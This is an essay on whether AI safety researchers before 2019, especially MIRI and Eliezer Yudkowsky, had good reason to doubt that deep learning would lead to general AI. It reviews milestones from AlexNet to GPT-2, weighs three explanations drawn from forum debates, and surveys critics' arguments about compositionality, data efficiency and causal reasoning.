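# Reasonable doubt before 2019 that deep learning would lead to general AI

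## Deep learning and AI safety research from 2012 to 2018

Deep learning is a way of building artificial intelligence (AI) by training a neural network with many layers on data, instead of writing out rules for it to follow. Between 2012 and 2018 it became the dominant method in image recognition, speech recognition and machine translation. Over the same years a small research field formed around AI safety, the study of how to keep very capable AI systems from doing serious harm. Many people in that field, especially those around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, thought deep learning was unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks that people can do.

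The doubt now looks like a mistake because the most capable AI systems of the 2020s came out of deep learning, but it may have been reasonable at the time. Many people outside the safety field shared it and had arguments for it. Alternatively, safety researchers may have held a theory of what intelligence must be that made neural networks look unpromising to them whatever the evidence. Choosing between these explanations takes some knowledge of the technology and care about what exactly the researchers doubted.

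### Neural networks and symbolic AI

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations, done by units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the result to the next layer, usually after one further step such as replacing a negative result with zero. When a network labels a photograph, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels and the outputs are scores for possible labels, such as cat, dog and lorry. An open textbook chapter for teachers, *deep neural networks*, compares the layers to workers, the first of whom detects edges and passes them to a second, who detects contours, and so on.

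Training sets the network's weights. The program starts with random weights, runs an example through the network, measures how far the answer is from the right one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. If *E* is the error and *w* a weight, the new weight is *w* − η · ∂*E*/∂*w*, where ∂*E*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes and η is a small step size. For example, a single unit with inputs 1 and 2 and weights 0.5 and −0.1 has an output of 0.3. If the right answer is 1 and the error is the square of the gap, the error is 0.49. With a step size of 0.05, the rule moves the weights to 0.57 and 0.04, the output rises to 0.65, and the error falls to about 0.12. Deep learning repeats this process for millions of weights and many examples. Researchers call training "end to end" when one such process adjusts the whole network, from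 raw input to final answer, with no hand-built stages in between.

*Dive into Deep Learning*, another textbook, describes a program's parameters as knobs in its introduction. To make a device respond to its wake word, engineers collect labelled recordings, define a flexible program with many knobs, and use the data to find the settings that work best, instead of designing a recogniser themselves.

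Symbolic AI differs from deep learning in ways that matter for safety as well as performance. People write down facts and rules in a logical notation, and the program draws conclusions from them. For example, if Ann is a parent of Bob, and Bob is a parent of Carol, then Ann is a grandparent of Carol. Anyone can inspect the rule and check the step. But somebody has to supply the rules, and nobody ever managed to write adequate ones for recognising a cat in a photograph. A trained neural network can recognise the cat, but its "rules" are millions of numbers that nobody chose and nobody can simply read.

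Scaling means improving a system by using more computation, more data and larger networks while leaving the method largely unchanged. By 2018, hardly anyone denied that deep learning was useful, but people disagreed about whether scaling it, perhaps with modest refinements, could produce AGI or whether something essential was missing.

### What an observer could see, 2012 to 2019

The deep learning results that drew general attention began in 2012 with image recognition. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, described a network with 60 million weights, trained to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 classes. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 18.9% of test images from the 2010 ImageNet contest, a considerably lower error rate than any earlier system's. A version of the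 network, AlexNet, won the 2012 contest, and computer vision researchers switched to deep learning in large numbers. The basic design was more than twenty years old, and the changes were largely in the size of the network, the supply of labelled images and the use of fast graphics chips. An alert observer could therefore already have taken the result as evidence for scaling, but could equally have seen it as a breakthrough only in perception.

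Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind, a London company, showed in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (December 2013) that a network could learn to play video games from the screen alone. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards (here, changes in the game score) without being given correct answers. The network took in the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and estimated the total future score after each possible joystick action. Training reduced the difference between the estimate for an action and the reward that followed plus the best estimate from the next screen, slightly discounted. Using the same design and training settings for all seven games, the system beat all earlier methods on six and a human expert on three.

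Mnih and colleagues described why most researchers had turned away from their approach before the Atari result. Two decades earlier, a program called TD-Gammon had learned to play backgammon at a superhuman level with a small neural network. Similar attempts in chess, Go and checkers were less successful, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice forced the program to explore. Others showed that combining this kind of learning with neural networks could make the estimates diverge, and most of the field returned to simpler methods with better guarantees. The consensus against the approach was therefore an informed one, based on real failures and some mathematics, and the Atari result did much to overturn it. However, the team trained the network afresh for each game, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning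 and games, a few Atari games remained difficult, and a system that succeeded across 57 games arrived only in 2020.

Deep learning's success at Go reached the public. In January 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) presented AlphaGo, which DeepMind, by then part of Google, had trained first on human experts' games and then on games against itself. One kind of network selected candidate moves and another evaluated positions. Without search, the networks played about as well as the best earlier programs, which relied on simulating thousands of random games. Combined with a search through possible continuations, they won 99.8% of games against other programs and beat the European champion 5–0, a feat that people had expected to be at least ten years away. In March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, 4–1.

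On Google's blog just after the match, the DeepMind team admitted that the score had surprised them too. They called the result a small but significant step and wrote that they were "still a long way" from a machine that could flexibly learn the full range of human intellectual tasks. Ten years later, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), described the match as the beginning of the modern era in AI. Both statements may be sincere, but only the first was available to a safety researcher choosing a project in 2016, and it came from people with every reason to promote the result.

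The 2017 development that now looks most important drew much less attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models, as a better way to translate. Until then, leading systems had mostly processed a sentence one word at a time, with each step depending on the one before. A transformer compares all the words with one another at once. For each word, it computes how relevant every other word is, turns those scores into weights that sum to one, and forms a weighted average of the information attached to the words. Because the comparisons can run in parallel, training is fast. The larger model trained in three and a half days on eight graphics chips and scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation by BLEU, a standard measure of closeness to human translations, more than two points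 above the previous best. In June 2017, it was correct to read the paper as news about translation. Readers would have had to infer that parallel processing would also make it practical to train enormously larger networks, and few had a reason to do so.

OpenAI announced GPT-1 on 11 June 2018 in a post titled *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning*. In the paper *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues describe how they first trained a transformer to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it a little further on labelled examples of each task. This one general model set new records on 9 of 12 language tests, often against systems designed for a single test. It beat the previous best by 8.9 percentage points at choosing the right ending for a short story. However, it scored 56% on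 one small set of reasoning problems, below an older system's 61.7%, and it still needed labelled examples for each new task to reach its best scores.

The period closes with OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) describes the model as a direct scale-up of GPT-1, with more than ten times as many weights (1.5 billion) and more than ten times as much data. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, yet it could answer questions, summarise and translate to some extent without training specific to those tasks. It scored poorly on them compared with specialised systems. Its text sometimes described fires burning under water, and even on familiar topics only about half the samples were reasonable. Still, OpenAI expected more computation and data to bring further gains. Before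 GPT-2, people who believed in scaling had to argue mostly from trends on narrower tasks. Afterwards anyone could read pages of fluent text produced by scaling up the same method, and the earlier doubts became harder to defend.

### Who the safety researchers were

The AI safety field was so small that the views of a few dozen people could set its direction. In *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, an article for the research project AI Impacts, Farquhar (2017) estimated that the field spent about $3.3 million in 2015, roughly double the previous year's total, and about $6.6 million in 2016. MIRI received the largest share.

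MIRI was the oldest of the groups. It began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and changed its name in 2013. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates the field's move into the mainstream from the same year. MIRI's main research was mathematical work on idealised reasoning and decision-making, called agent foundations.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford combined philosophy with forecasting and strategy. Its director, Nick Bostrom, published *Superintelligence*, the field's best-known book, in 2014. Its researchers also helped to survey hundreds of AI researchers about the future of AI, and the Future of Life Institute's *FHI quarterly update July 2017* (2017) lists the survey among FHI's main outputs. Views within FHI differed, and Drexler (2019) complained in an FHI report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, that studies of superintelligence typically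 assumed a mind-like agent pursuing goals rationally. He argued that theorists had first developed this abstraction as an idealised model of human decision-makers, while the AI systems then under development looked quite unlike minds.

More university groups began studying AI safety after 2012. Two centres at Cambridge studied catastrophic risks and the wider consequences of AI. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell, worked on machines that learn what people want by observing them. Marcus Hutter's group at the Australian National University analysed mathematical models of ideal learning agents. Everitt, Lea and Hutter still called the field "emerging" in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018).

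DeepMind and OpenAI formed the first laboratory safety teams. These teams worked directly with neural networks, for example by training them on human judgements of their behaviour when nobody could write the goal down as a score. Farquhar noted that several of their key people had come from the non-profit and academic groups. By 2017, part of the field had already moved its work to deep learning, so the charge against the field applies far more to MIRI and the people close to it than to the laboratory teams.

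### What "discounting deep learning" can mean

Researchers might have set deep learning aside for different reasons. Some might have believed that it would never reach AGI, however large the networks, because it lacked something general intelligence requires. Others might have thought it could reach AGI but doubted that it would soon. Still others might have thought it quite likely to reach AGI, perhaps even quickly, but believed that nobody could make such a system safe, so it was more useful to look for a different foundation.

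Evidence such as AlphaGo's success affects these beliefs differently. People who thought deep learning was incapable of AGI in principle had little reason to change their minds, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and most of life has neither. People who doubted the timing had more reason to change their minds, since a milestone had arrived about ten years earlier than expected. For people who thought such systems could not be made safe, the match was bad news and, if anything, a reason to work faster on the alternative.

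Someone who said "deep learning won't be enough" could have held any of these beliefs, and people at the time did not always specify which. Some surely held more than one. The DeepMind team's comment after the Lee Sedol match was about how far off general AI was, and is not evidence that the team thought deep learning could never lead to it. The safety researchers' statements need the same careful reading.

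### Justifying a belief and explaining it

People who argue about this history often confuse whether the doubt was defensible on the evidence then available with whether that evidence actually led the researchers to their choices.

Suppose a woman turns down a second-hand car because it is green. A mechanic has found that the gearbox is failing, but she never opened his report. The gearbox justifies her decision but doesn't explain it, since she would have refused the car even if the report had been clean. Her brother reads the same report carefully, misunderstands a line about the brakes, and refuses the car for that reason. The report does explain his decision, even though he misread it.

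Safety researchers could have been in either position, or they could have judged good evidence correctly. Showing that many machine learning experts doubted deep learning for good reasons in 2016 would make the safety researchers' view defensible, but it would not show whether they had listened to those experts. Similarly, proof that MIRI's choices followed from its own theory of intelligence would explain those choices without showing that the doubt was unreasonable. The success of deep learning after 2019 does not by itself settle whether the doubt was reasonable, just as the green car could have run for another ten years and still have been a bad buy given the mechanic's report.

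## Three explanations of why safety researchers discounted deep learning

Most of the argument about why MIRI discounted deep learning dates from 2021 or later, after the technology had succeeded. It appears in forum comments and one book review, and is mostly about Eliezer Yudkowsky. He founded MIRI, and his blog posts of the late 2000s shaped how many people in the safety field thought about AI. Critics have reread those posts to judge how far to trust his current warnings, and colleagues have defended him, so few of the participants are neutral. What they say about Yudkowsky may also not apply to everyone at MIRI, let alone the whole field.

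Their answers amount to three explanations. The shared-doubt explanation is that safety researchers doubted deep learning for the same good reasons as other informed people. The framing explanation is that the researchers' own theory of intelligence misled them. The alignability explanation is that they set neural networks aside because they thought nobody could align them (make them pursue the goals people want), however capable the networks became.

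### Shared doubt

In 2023 a user of LessWrong, an online forum where much of the safety field's early discussion took place, asked when and why Yudkowsky had changed his mind about neural networks. In 2008 he had mocked them as a thirty-year-old idea that people still marketed as a revolution. By 2023 he was warning that companies scaling them up might soon produce something smarter than humanity. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer known for a long essay on scaling, replied that Yudkowsky had never denied that neural networks could work, but had got the timing wrong, as had Branwen and nearly everyone else on the forum who had looked into the subject.

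Branwen was relying partly on his own memory of 2008. He was interested in neural networks then because he thought it obvious that, since the human brain is a network of neurons, some neural network must be capable of general intelligence. But this argument didn't help him predict when one would be built. Even Jürgen Schmidhuber, who promoted his laboratory's networks tirelessly, had little more to show than a win in a contest to read handwritten digits. Anyone judging by results would have put general AI from neural networks in the distant future.

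Branwen allowed one exception, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who expected deep learning to reach human level in the mid-2020s. But Branwen thought Legg was partly right for the wrong reasons. Half of Legg's confidence came from the steady growth of computing power and half from discoveries in neuroscience, and DeepMind later abandoned most of the research those discoveries inspired. If the best forecaster of the period relied on something that turned out not to matter much, other people had less reason to follow him.

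Set out as an argument, the explanation runs as follows:

1. In the years when safety researchers formed their views, neural networks had achieved little that suggested general AI was near.
2. Almost everyone who examined them, inside the safety field and outside it, judged them to be very far off.
3. Safety researchers reached their own view by looking at the same disappointing results.

Therefore their doubt was an ordinary misjudgement of timing, and we need no special theory of how they went wrong. Without the claim about how they reached their view, the argument would show that their doubt was reasonable but not why they held it.

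One person who replied to Branwen remembered the 2000s differently. They recalled a 2007 lecture at Google by Geoffrey Hinton, later one of the three researchers behind AlexNet, and said the work felt like the first qualitative leap in decades. Hinton's network was trained to compress an image of a handwritten character through smaller and smaller layers, down to a few dozen units, and then reconstruct the original. This training needed no labels, so the network could learn from a great deal of data. A small second network then learned from labelled examples which character each compressed version represented.

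Doubt was harder to justify late in the period than in 2008. By 2016 a sceptic had to explain AlexNet, the Atari results and AlphaGo, and could no longer argue that nobody had anything to show. In a separate exchange, Branwen described Yudkowsky as still doubting that deep learning would get from early successes such as AlphaGo to AGI. Branwen attributed his own earlier change of mind to reading the deep learning literature much more closely and collecting examples of larger networks doing better. His account implies that the published evidence could persuade someone who followed it.

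### Framing

*More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier's review in the magazine *Asterisk*, discusses *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Collier accepts much of the shared-doubt explanation. She writes that Yudkowsky, "like mainstream AI researchers at the time", saw little potential in deep learning, and she credits him with admitting the mistake. But it bothers her that the admission changed so little.

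In 2006, according to Collier, Yudkowsky assumed that people would design advanced AI by hand. He argued that an AI's values would change suddenly and drastically as it improved itself into a superintelligence. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares write about neural networks, which developers train without designing what goes on inside them, and argue that the training will produce strange values that nobody chose. The technology and much of the reasoning have changed, but the conclusion is still that superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone. Collier suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares use facts about current AI when the facts help their case and rely on pure reason when they don't.

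This complaint is about what Yudkowsky did after neural networks succeeded, and by itself does not explain why he doubted them before. It supports the framing explanation only if he had the same habit earlier, and used a theory formed in the 2000s to decide in advance how much any result from neural networks could matter. Vaniver (2025), a sympathetic reader who linked to her review in the LessWrong post *More Was Possible*, was torn over whether it was sensible to complain that the book never explains why MIRI's worldview still holds after nearly two decades.

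Vaniver had a longer argument about the old posts with Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher. Turner collected passages in which Yudkowsky wrote that he was "no fan of neurons", that neural networks had gone three decades without producing general intelligence, and that a typical trained network resembled a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. Turner asked readers how likely each passage would be if Yudkowsky expected neural networks to work, and how likely if he did not. He thought the passages clearly favored the second possibility. However, this comparison can help show whether Yudkowsky doubted neural networks, but not why, because someone who had merely absorbed the general pessimism of 2008 might have written the same passages.

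Critics who want to explain the doubt have to find a theory in the posts, which is hard. DirectedEvolution, a pseudonymous commenter, complained in *All of DirectedEvolution's Comments + Replies* that Yudkowsky often made vague qualitative judgements that he or his defenders could later reinterpret as correct. But DirectedEvolution did find one fairly definite claim. Yudkowsky had written that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know about flight is that birds somehow do it, and that you need a concept of lift. DirectedEvolution took him to mean that engineers must understand intelligence before they can build a highly capable AI, let alone a safe one.

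Yudkowsky accepted that an exact copy of a human brain or a rerun of natural selection would work without such understanding. He was much more doubtful about running advanced neural network algorithms on very powerful computers, which he listed among the ways people convince themselves that they can do without a theory. As a counterexample, DirectedEvolution cited the Montgolfier brothers, who had seen fabric float above a fire and thought the smoke was lifting it. Their balloon flew even though their theory was wrong. Turner said he had shared several of these reactions, and that the posts were important evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement.

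The argument, then, has these steps:

1. Yudkowsky, and the colleagues who followed him, believed that people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it, short of copying a brain or repeating evolution.
2. Developers can train a large neural network without understanding how it does what it does.
3. Neural networks therefore looked to these researchers like a way of avoiding the real problem, and good results did not count for as much as they should have.

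Therefore it was their own theory that produced the doubt, and they would have held it even if the results had been more encouraging.

Vaniver agreed with only part of this. He didn't claim that Yudkowsky had foreseen the success of deep learning, but he thought people were judging the predictions of an oversimplified version of Yudkowsky. In one of the posts that Turner quoted, for example, Yudkowsky was enthusiastic about a robot that ran on a neural network. Another participant thought the robot supported the critics. Its network had about twenty neurons, each with a name and its own equation, and the builders knew exactly how it worked. Someone with the theory that DirectedEvolution described would admire that network and still dismiss one with millions of trained weights.

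Vaniver's main reply was about what "neural networks" meant in 2007. He argued that getting from there to AlphaGo required finding the right design and buying fast enough computers, which were nearly all of the difficulty. Enthusiasts who said only that neural networks resemble the brain had solved neither problem. Turner answered that nobody expects AGI from experiments that have already failed to produce it, and that the interesting question is which line of research deserved hope. On that question, Vaniver conceded that the posts were evidence against Yudkowsky's taste in what would work, though not necessarily against his taste in what people could align.

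Vaniver also thought that even if Yudkowsky had seen the potential of modern neural networks, he would probably have kept it out of his public writing, because he would not have wanted to encourage a technology he considered unsafe. If so, the absence of such a prediction from his writing would not show that he had missed it. Turner replied that someone with that worry would do better to say nothing than to mock the idea in public. Yudkowsky could also have published a hash of his prediction, a short code computed from the text that would have revealed nothing at the time but let him prove later what he had written.

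Turner added that if such a hash would have raised our opinion of Yudkowsky as a forecaster, its absence must lower that opinion. This follows from the probability identity P(*H*) = P(*H*|*E*)·P(*E*) + P(*H*|not *E*)·P(not *E*), where *H* is "he forecasts AI well" and *E* is "a sealed prediction turns up". If we start at 50% confidence in *H*, see a 10% chance of a sealed prediction, and would go up to 90% on finding one, then finding none lowers our confidence to only about 46%. Vaniver objected that real people with limited time need a different way of keeping score, one that takes credit from people who predict wrongly but not from people who make no prediction. With figures like these, the two methods differ by only about four percentage points when no sealed prediction is found.

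### Alignability

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, summarized the third explanation in a 2021 comment. Another LessWrong user had told him that MIRI bet heavily against deep learning and lost. Bensinger agreed that this was true in two ways. First, Yudkowsky had not foreseen that neural networks would be important, and had expected approaches that were neither symbolic AI nor neural networks to reach milestones such as mastering Go. Second, MIRI thought that nobody could align systems of the current kind, so it bet its research on finding approaches that would be easier to align. Its researchers thought this would probably fail, but that the benefit if it succeeded justified the attempt.

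The failed forecast did not settle whether the research bet was sound. Bensinger said the error that would matter was having wrongly predicted that neural networks would be too opaque to align, and MIRI was as pessimistic about aligning them as ever. He wrote that people could align even deep neural networks given enough time, but he expected them to have at most a few years between the first AGI and someone using the technology to destroy the world.

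Branwen had made a similar point in his 2023 answer. He described Yudkowsky's main objection to neural networks as one about safety: nobody could see how they worked, so nobody could trust them with great power, but people might be able to trust a system designed from the start for mathematical analysis.

Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, went further in the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, while stressing that he could not speak for Yudkowsky. He said that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning was never central to MIRI's case, and that some of Yudkowsky's intuitions about which methods would work turned out wrong without changing the conclusion. Sabien compared this to playing Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, where you can predict that it will win even though you can't predict its moves. If anything, he thought, deep learning had made things worse,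 because aligning a machine would be hard even for people who understood every part of it.

In premises and conclusion:

1. An AI powerful enough to transform the world will be very dangerous unless its goals match what people want.
2. Getting the goals right is hard with any design, and harder when nobody can see how the system reaches its decisions.
3. A design that people understood from the beginning might make the problem solvable.

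Therefore it was reasonable to look for such a design, even for somebody who thought that neural networks would probably reach AGI first.

The kind of AI could be unimportant to MIRI's warning and still be central to its research. This would reconcile Bensinger and Sabien, who seem to disagree about how much the design mattered, since an organisation does not usually stake its research on something peripheral. Sabien made an exception for any design that might make reliable alignment possible at all, and MIRI was looking for such a design. In the same discussion, a MIRI employee called the agent foundations work "a slam dunk at the time", on the grounds that the team produced good research and that its ideas became basic to later discussions of agency. Both reasons apply whether or not the work was on the path to AGI.

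One critic in that discussion argued that nobody can show that every imaginable AGI would be highly dangerous without assuming something about how it works, and that the central question is therefore whether deep learning resembles human thought in the relevant respects. If the critic is right, MIRI's mistaken guesses about neural networks count against its warning as well as its forecasting.

### Where the explanations agree and conflict

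Most of these writers combine explanations. Branwen combines shared doubt about timing with a worry about safety, Bensinger describes both a failed forecast and a separate research bet, and Collier grants that the doubt was shared but criticises a theory that never changed. The explanations are compatible because shared doubt would explain a low forecast of what neural networks could do, while a worry about alignment would explain the choice to work on something else, whatever the forecast was.

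A researcher who chose agent foundations in 2010 might have thought, like her colleagues in computer science, that neural networks were decades from anything general. She might also have thought they would be unsafe. Either belief alone would have justified her choice. After AlphaGo's match in 2016, she could have given up her belief about timing and continued exactly the same work. A critic who looked only at her publications could not have told her from a colleague who had ignored the match.

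The alignability explanation cannot be complete, however, because Bensinger concedes that Yudkowsky misjudged what neural networks could do, and thinking a technology unsafe is no reason to think it won't work. Shared doubt and framing are the remaining candidates to explain the misjudgement. They conflict over what would have happened if the researchers had held no particular theory of intelligence. If they would have been just as sceptical, the theory made no difference and shared doubt is enough. If they would have taken the results of 2012 to 2016 more seriously, the theory was partly responsible for their scepticism.

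Another reason framing and alignability are hard to separate is that both begin with a dislike of systems that nobody understands. When an enthusiast praised neural networks for solving problems in ways nobody could explain, Yudkowsky replied in 2008 that not knowing how your AI works is bad. One of his defenders pointed out that he did not deny that the networks solved problems, which makes his reply sound like a worry about safety. But his remark about birds and lift reads more naturally as a claim about what engineers can build, and he may well have held both views.

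Several disagreements are about matters of fact:

- Branwen remembers neural networks as unimpressive to practically everyone in 2008, while the commenter who cited Hinton's lecture saw real promise in them a year earlier.
- Branwen names Legg as the only person who judged the prospects and timing correctly. But Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, posted on LessWrong itself in 2015, described simple designs combined with general-purpose learning as a path to AGI and "perhaps the only viable path". By then Cannell had the first breakthroughs to go on, so he is a better counterexample for the later years than for 2008.
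- DirectedEvolution reads Yudkowsky as saying that people must understand intelligence in order to build it. His defenders read him as saying that they must understand it in order to build it safely, and that a resemblance to the brain is a poor reason to expect success.
- Accounts differ on what Yudkowsky expected to work instead. The critic in the fundraiser discussion recalled him favouring symbolic AI in about 2015 or 2016, but in January 2026 added a note calling that recollection unreliable. Bensinger says that he expected neither symbolic AI nor neural networks to succeed, and in 2008 Yudkowsky had himself dismissed conventional symbolic systems as a route to general intelligence.
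- Vaniver thinks that Yudkowsky would have concealed a high opinion of neural networks if he had held one. Turner finds no sign in the posts that he held one.
- Sabien presents MIRI's case as having been much the same all along, with deep learning as an aggravating circumstance. Collier thinks that the argument from how developers train neural networks came later, in support of a conclusion that Yudkowsky had already reached by another route.

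## Abilities that critics said deep learning lacked

The shared-doubt explanation depends on there having been good reasons to doubt deep learning, and critics gave many. *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (AI Impacts, 2019) lists reasons that were in print by August 2019. Some are based on AI's record of failed predictions and would apply to almost any method. The others are abilities that general intelligence seems to need and that neural networks seemed unable to learn, such as combining familiar ideas in new ways, managing with little data, reasoning about causes, or using common sense when something unexpected happens.

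AI Impacts noted that you can dispute an argument like this by denying either that general intelligence needs the ability or that current methods can't produce it. Researchers have since collected a good deal of evidence on what those methods can produce, and the evidence is mixed.

The critics claimed less than people sometimes remember. In *Deep Learning*, Gary Marcus (2018), a psychologist at New York University, listed ten limits, and nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far". He thought that researchers would have to add other techniques to deep learning to reach AGI, but he wanted to keep it as "one tool among many", so even a reader who fully agreed with him would have expected neural networks to be part of the answer. Most of these critiques appeared between 2015 and 2019, years after Yudkowsky's posts about neural networks, so they can help show that his doubt was defensible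 but can't be the source of it.

### Combining familiar parts in new ways

Anyone who knows what "run", "jump" and "run twice" mean can understand "jump twice" the first time they hear it. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought depends on this ability, called systematic compositionality, and that neural networks lack it because they only learn associations. They concluded that neural networks were not plausible models of the mind. This is a claim about psychology, but it is a problem for AGI too. A machine might do most intellectual tasks without working as a mind does, but if it needed examples of every combination, it would need an impossible amount of data.

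Marcus tested a very small version of the claim in 1997. He trained networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, but showed them only even numbers, which always end in 0 in binary. The networks then copied some even numbers they had not seen, but failed on all the odd ones because they had learned to leave the last output switched off. Given 1111 (15), for example, they produced 1110 (14). Adding more units or layers made no difference.

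Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, ran a much larger test on recurrent networks, the kind that then dominated machine translation. They built a set of 20,910 commands, called SCAN, from 13 words, each command with exactly one correct series of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left twice, jump once and walk three times. The networks took in each command one word at a time, then produced the actions one at a time. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of the networks, training each about five times from different random weights, and always held some commands out of training for the test.

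| Commands kept back for the test | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| All commands that take more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left", which the networks had met only on its own | 90.3% |
| All combinations with "jump", which the networks had met only on its own | 1.2% |

The networks relied on having practised an action in combination with others, as the contrast between "turn left" and "jump" shows. Turning left is part of many other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had often produced that action in combination. They had produced a jump only in response to the single word. When Lake and Baroni added eight combinations with "jump" to the training, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%, whereas a person would need none. Even the network that did well on "turn left" made mistakes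 that nobody who understood the rule would make. For example, it could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

Other researchers soon questioned the test. *Jump to better conclusions*, a direct reply from 2018, argued that SCAN does not necessarily measure strong generalisation. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) explains a more specific flaw in the test with long commands. "Walk around left thrice" takes 24 actions by itself, so the training commands could not include anything of that form, yet about 80% of the test commands did. The low score therefore reflects this gap in the training commands as well as trouble with length. The "jump" result was harder to dismiss. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that a follow-up with other combinations of familiar words confirmed the basic finding, and that networks of a different design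 did better but still made unsystematic errors.

In 2018, SCAN was good evidence about networks that started from random weights and learned one small artificial language, but it could not show what a network would do if it had already learned a real language.

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested a version of GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, on SCAN without training it on SCAN. They wrote eight examples of how to break a long command into shorter ones and 14 examples of how to turn commands into actions, and the model then solved the pieces in order. It scored 99.7% on the long commands, where the best network of 2017 had scored 20.8%. But with the 14 examples alone it scored only 16.2%, so people had to show it how to divide up the problem. They had also chosen examples that covered the meaning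 of everything in SCAN, and the model had already encountered the word "jump" in the vast amount of ordinary English it was trained on.

Six years after SCAN, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used words that really were new. They trained a standard transformer on a long series of small puzzles, each in a different invented language, so it had to work out the meanings each time. Then they gave the network and 25 people the same 14 examples of an unfamiliar language and asked for responses to ten new instructions. The people followed the rules exactly in 80.7% of their answers, and the network in 82.4%. The scores are close partly because Lake and Baroni had mixed human-like errors into the training at roughly the human rate. More impressively, their most systematic network got every instruction right when they took its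 best answer to each. The same approach cut errors on the "jump" test to below 1%.

The 2023 network had no symbolic parts or hand-written rules, so Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim is false if it is about what neural networks can ever do. However, ordinary training does not guarantee the ability. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 27% to 95% when networks had to recognise combinations of visual features they had not seen together. More images of the same kind did not solve the problem, though a greater variety of concepts helped.

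### Learning from little data and using it elsewhere

Marcus used an invented word to illustrate how much data deep learning needed. A "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. After reading that definition, you can say whether you have a schmister, whether your best friend has one, and whether your parents are likely to. Deep learning in 2018 could not learn a concept from a definition, and worked best with thousands or millions of examples.

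*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compared a professional gamer with the 2015 version of DeepMind's Atari system at Frostbite, a game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and then has to get inside before time runs out. The gamer had about two hours of practice. The system had the equivalent of 924 hours and went back over each moment of play about eight more times, but it performed less than 10% as well as the gamer.

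Later versions of the system reached 83% and then 96% of the professional's score, but they learned slowly. After two hours, the 83% version was below 3.5%, hardly better than pressing buttons at random. It was at 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231 hours. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the professional within about 20 minutes.

People could also change their goals. Lake, Ullman and colleagues suggested playing Frostbite for the lowest possible score, touching every ice floe exactly once, or beating a friend by only a little to avoid embarrassing them. A person can try any of these immediately, but the Atari system would have needed substantial retraining for each.

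Networks also performed worse after small changes to a familiar task. Marcus described an experiment by the company Vicarious with Breakout, in which the player knocks down a wall of bricks with a ball and paddle. An improved successor to DeepMind's system had learned the game, but failed when the researchers moved the paddle up or down or put an extra wall in the middle of the screen. Robin Jia and Percy Liang added an irrelevant sentence to passages that networks had to answer questions about, and the average accuracy of 16 networks dropped from 75% to 36%.

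A reviewer of the paper objected before publication that the Frostbite comparison was unfair, because people bring prior knowledge to a video game. Lake, Ullman and colleagues agreed, and said this was another way of making their point that a machine must bring a lot of knowledge to each new task to learn like a person. They left open whether that knowledge should be built in or learned, which makes their paper a weaker case against deep learning than it first appears. If learned knowledge is good enough, a network could acquire it by training on something else first, as GPT-1 did two years later.

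Hinton and Yann LeCun, another of deep learning's pioneers, were recommending that networks learn without human labels, for example by predicting the next frame of a film. Marcus thought the idea useful, but he wrote that such systems would still need a lot of data and lack explicit variables, and he saw no progress there towards open-ended inference. His paper came out five months before GPT-1, which learned from text in much the same way.

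Marcus was right that deep learning would continue to need a lot of data. GPT-2 already needed far more text than anyone could read. But a model needs most of this data only once, before anyone has chosen a task. For a specific task, Zhou and colleagues used 14 examples, where earlier specialised systems had used a full training set of more than 15,000. Lake and Baroni's 2023 experiment with invented languages is also a fair substitute for Marcus's "schmister" example, since the network had to use new words correctly after a few examples, without any change to its weights.

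### Cause and effect

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the objection that came closest to a proof. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorted questions about the world into three levels:

- **Seeing.** What does one thing tell us about another? P(*y* | *x*) is the probability of *y* in the cases where we observe *x*.
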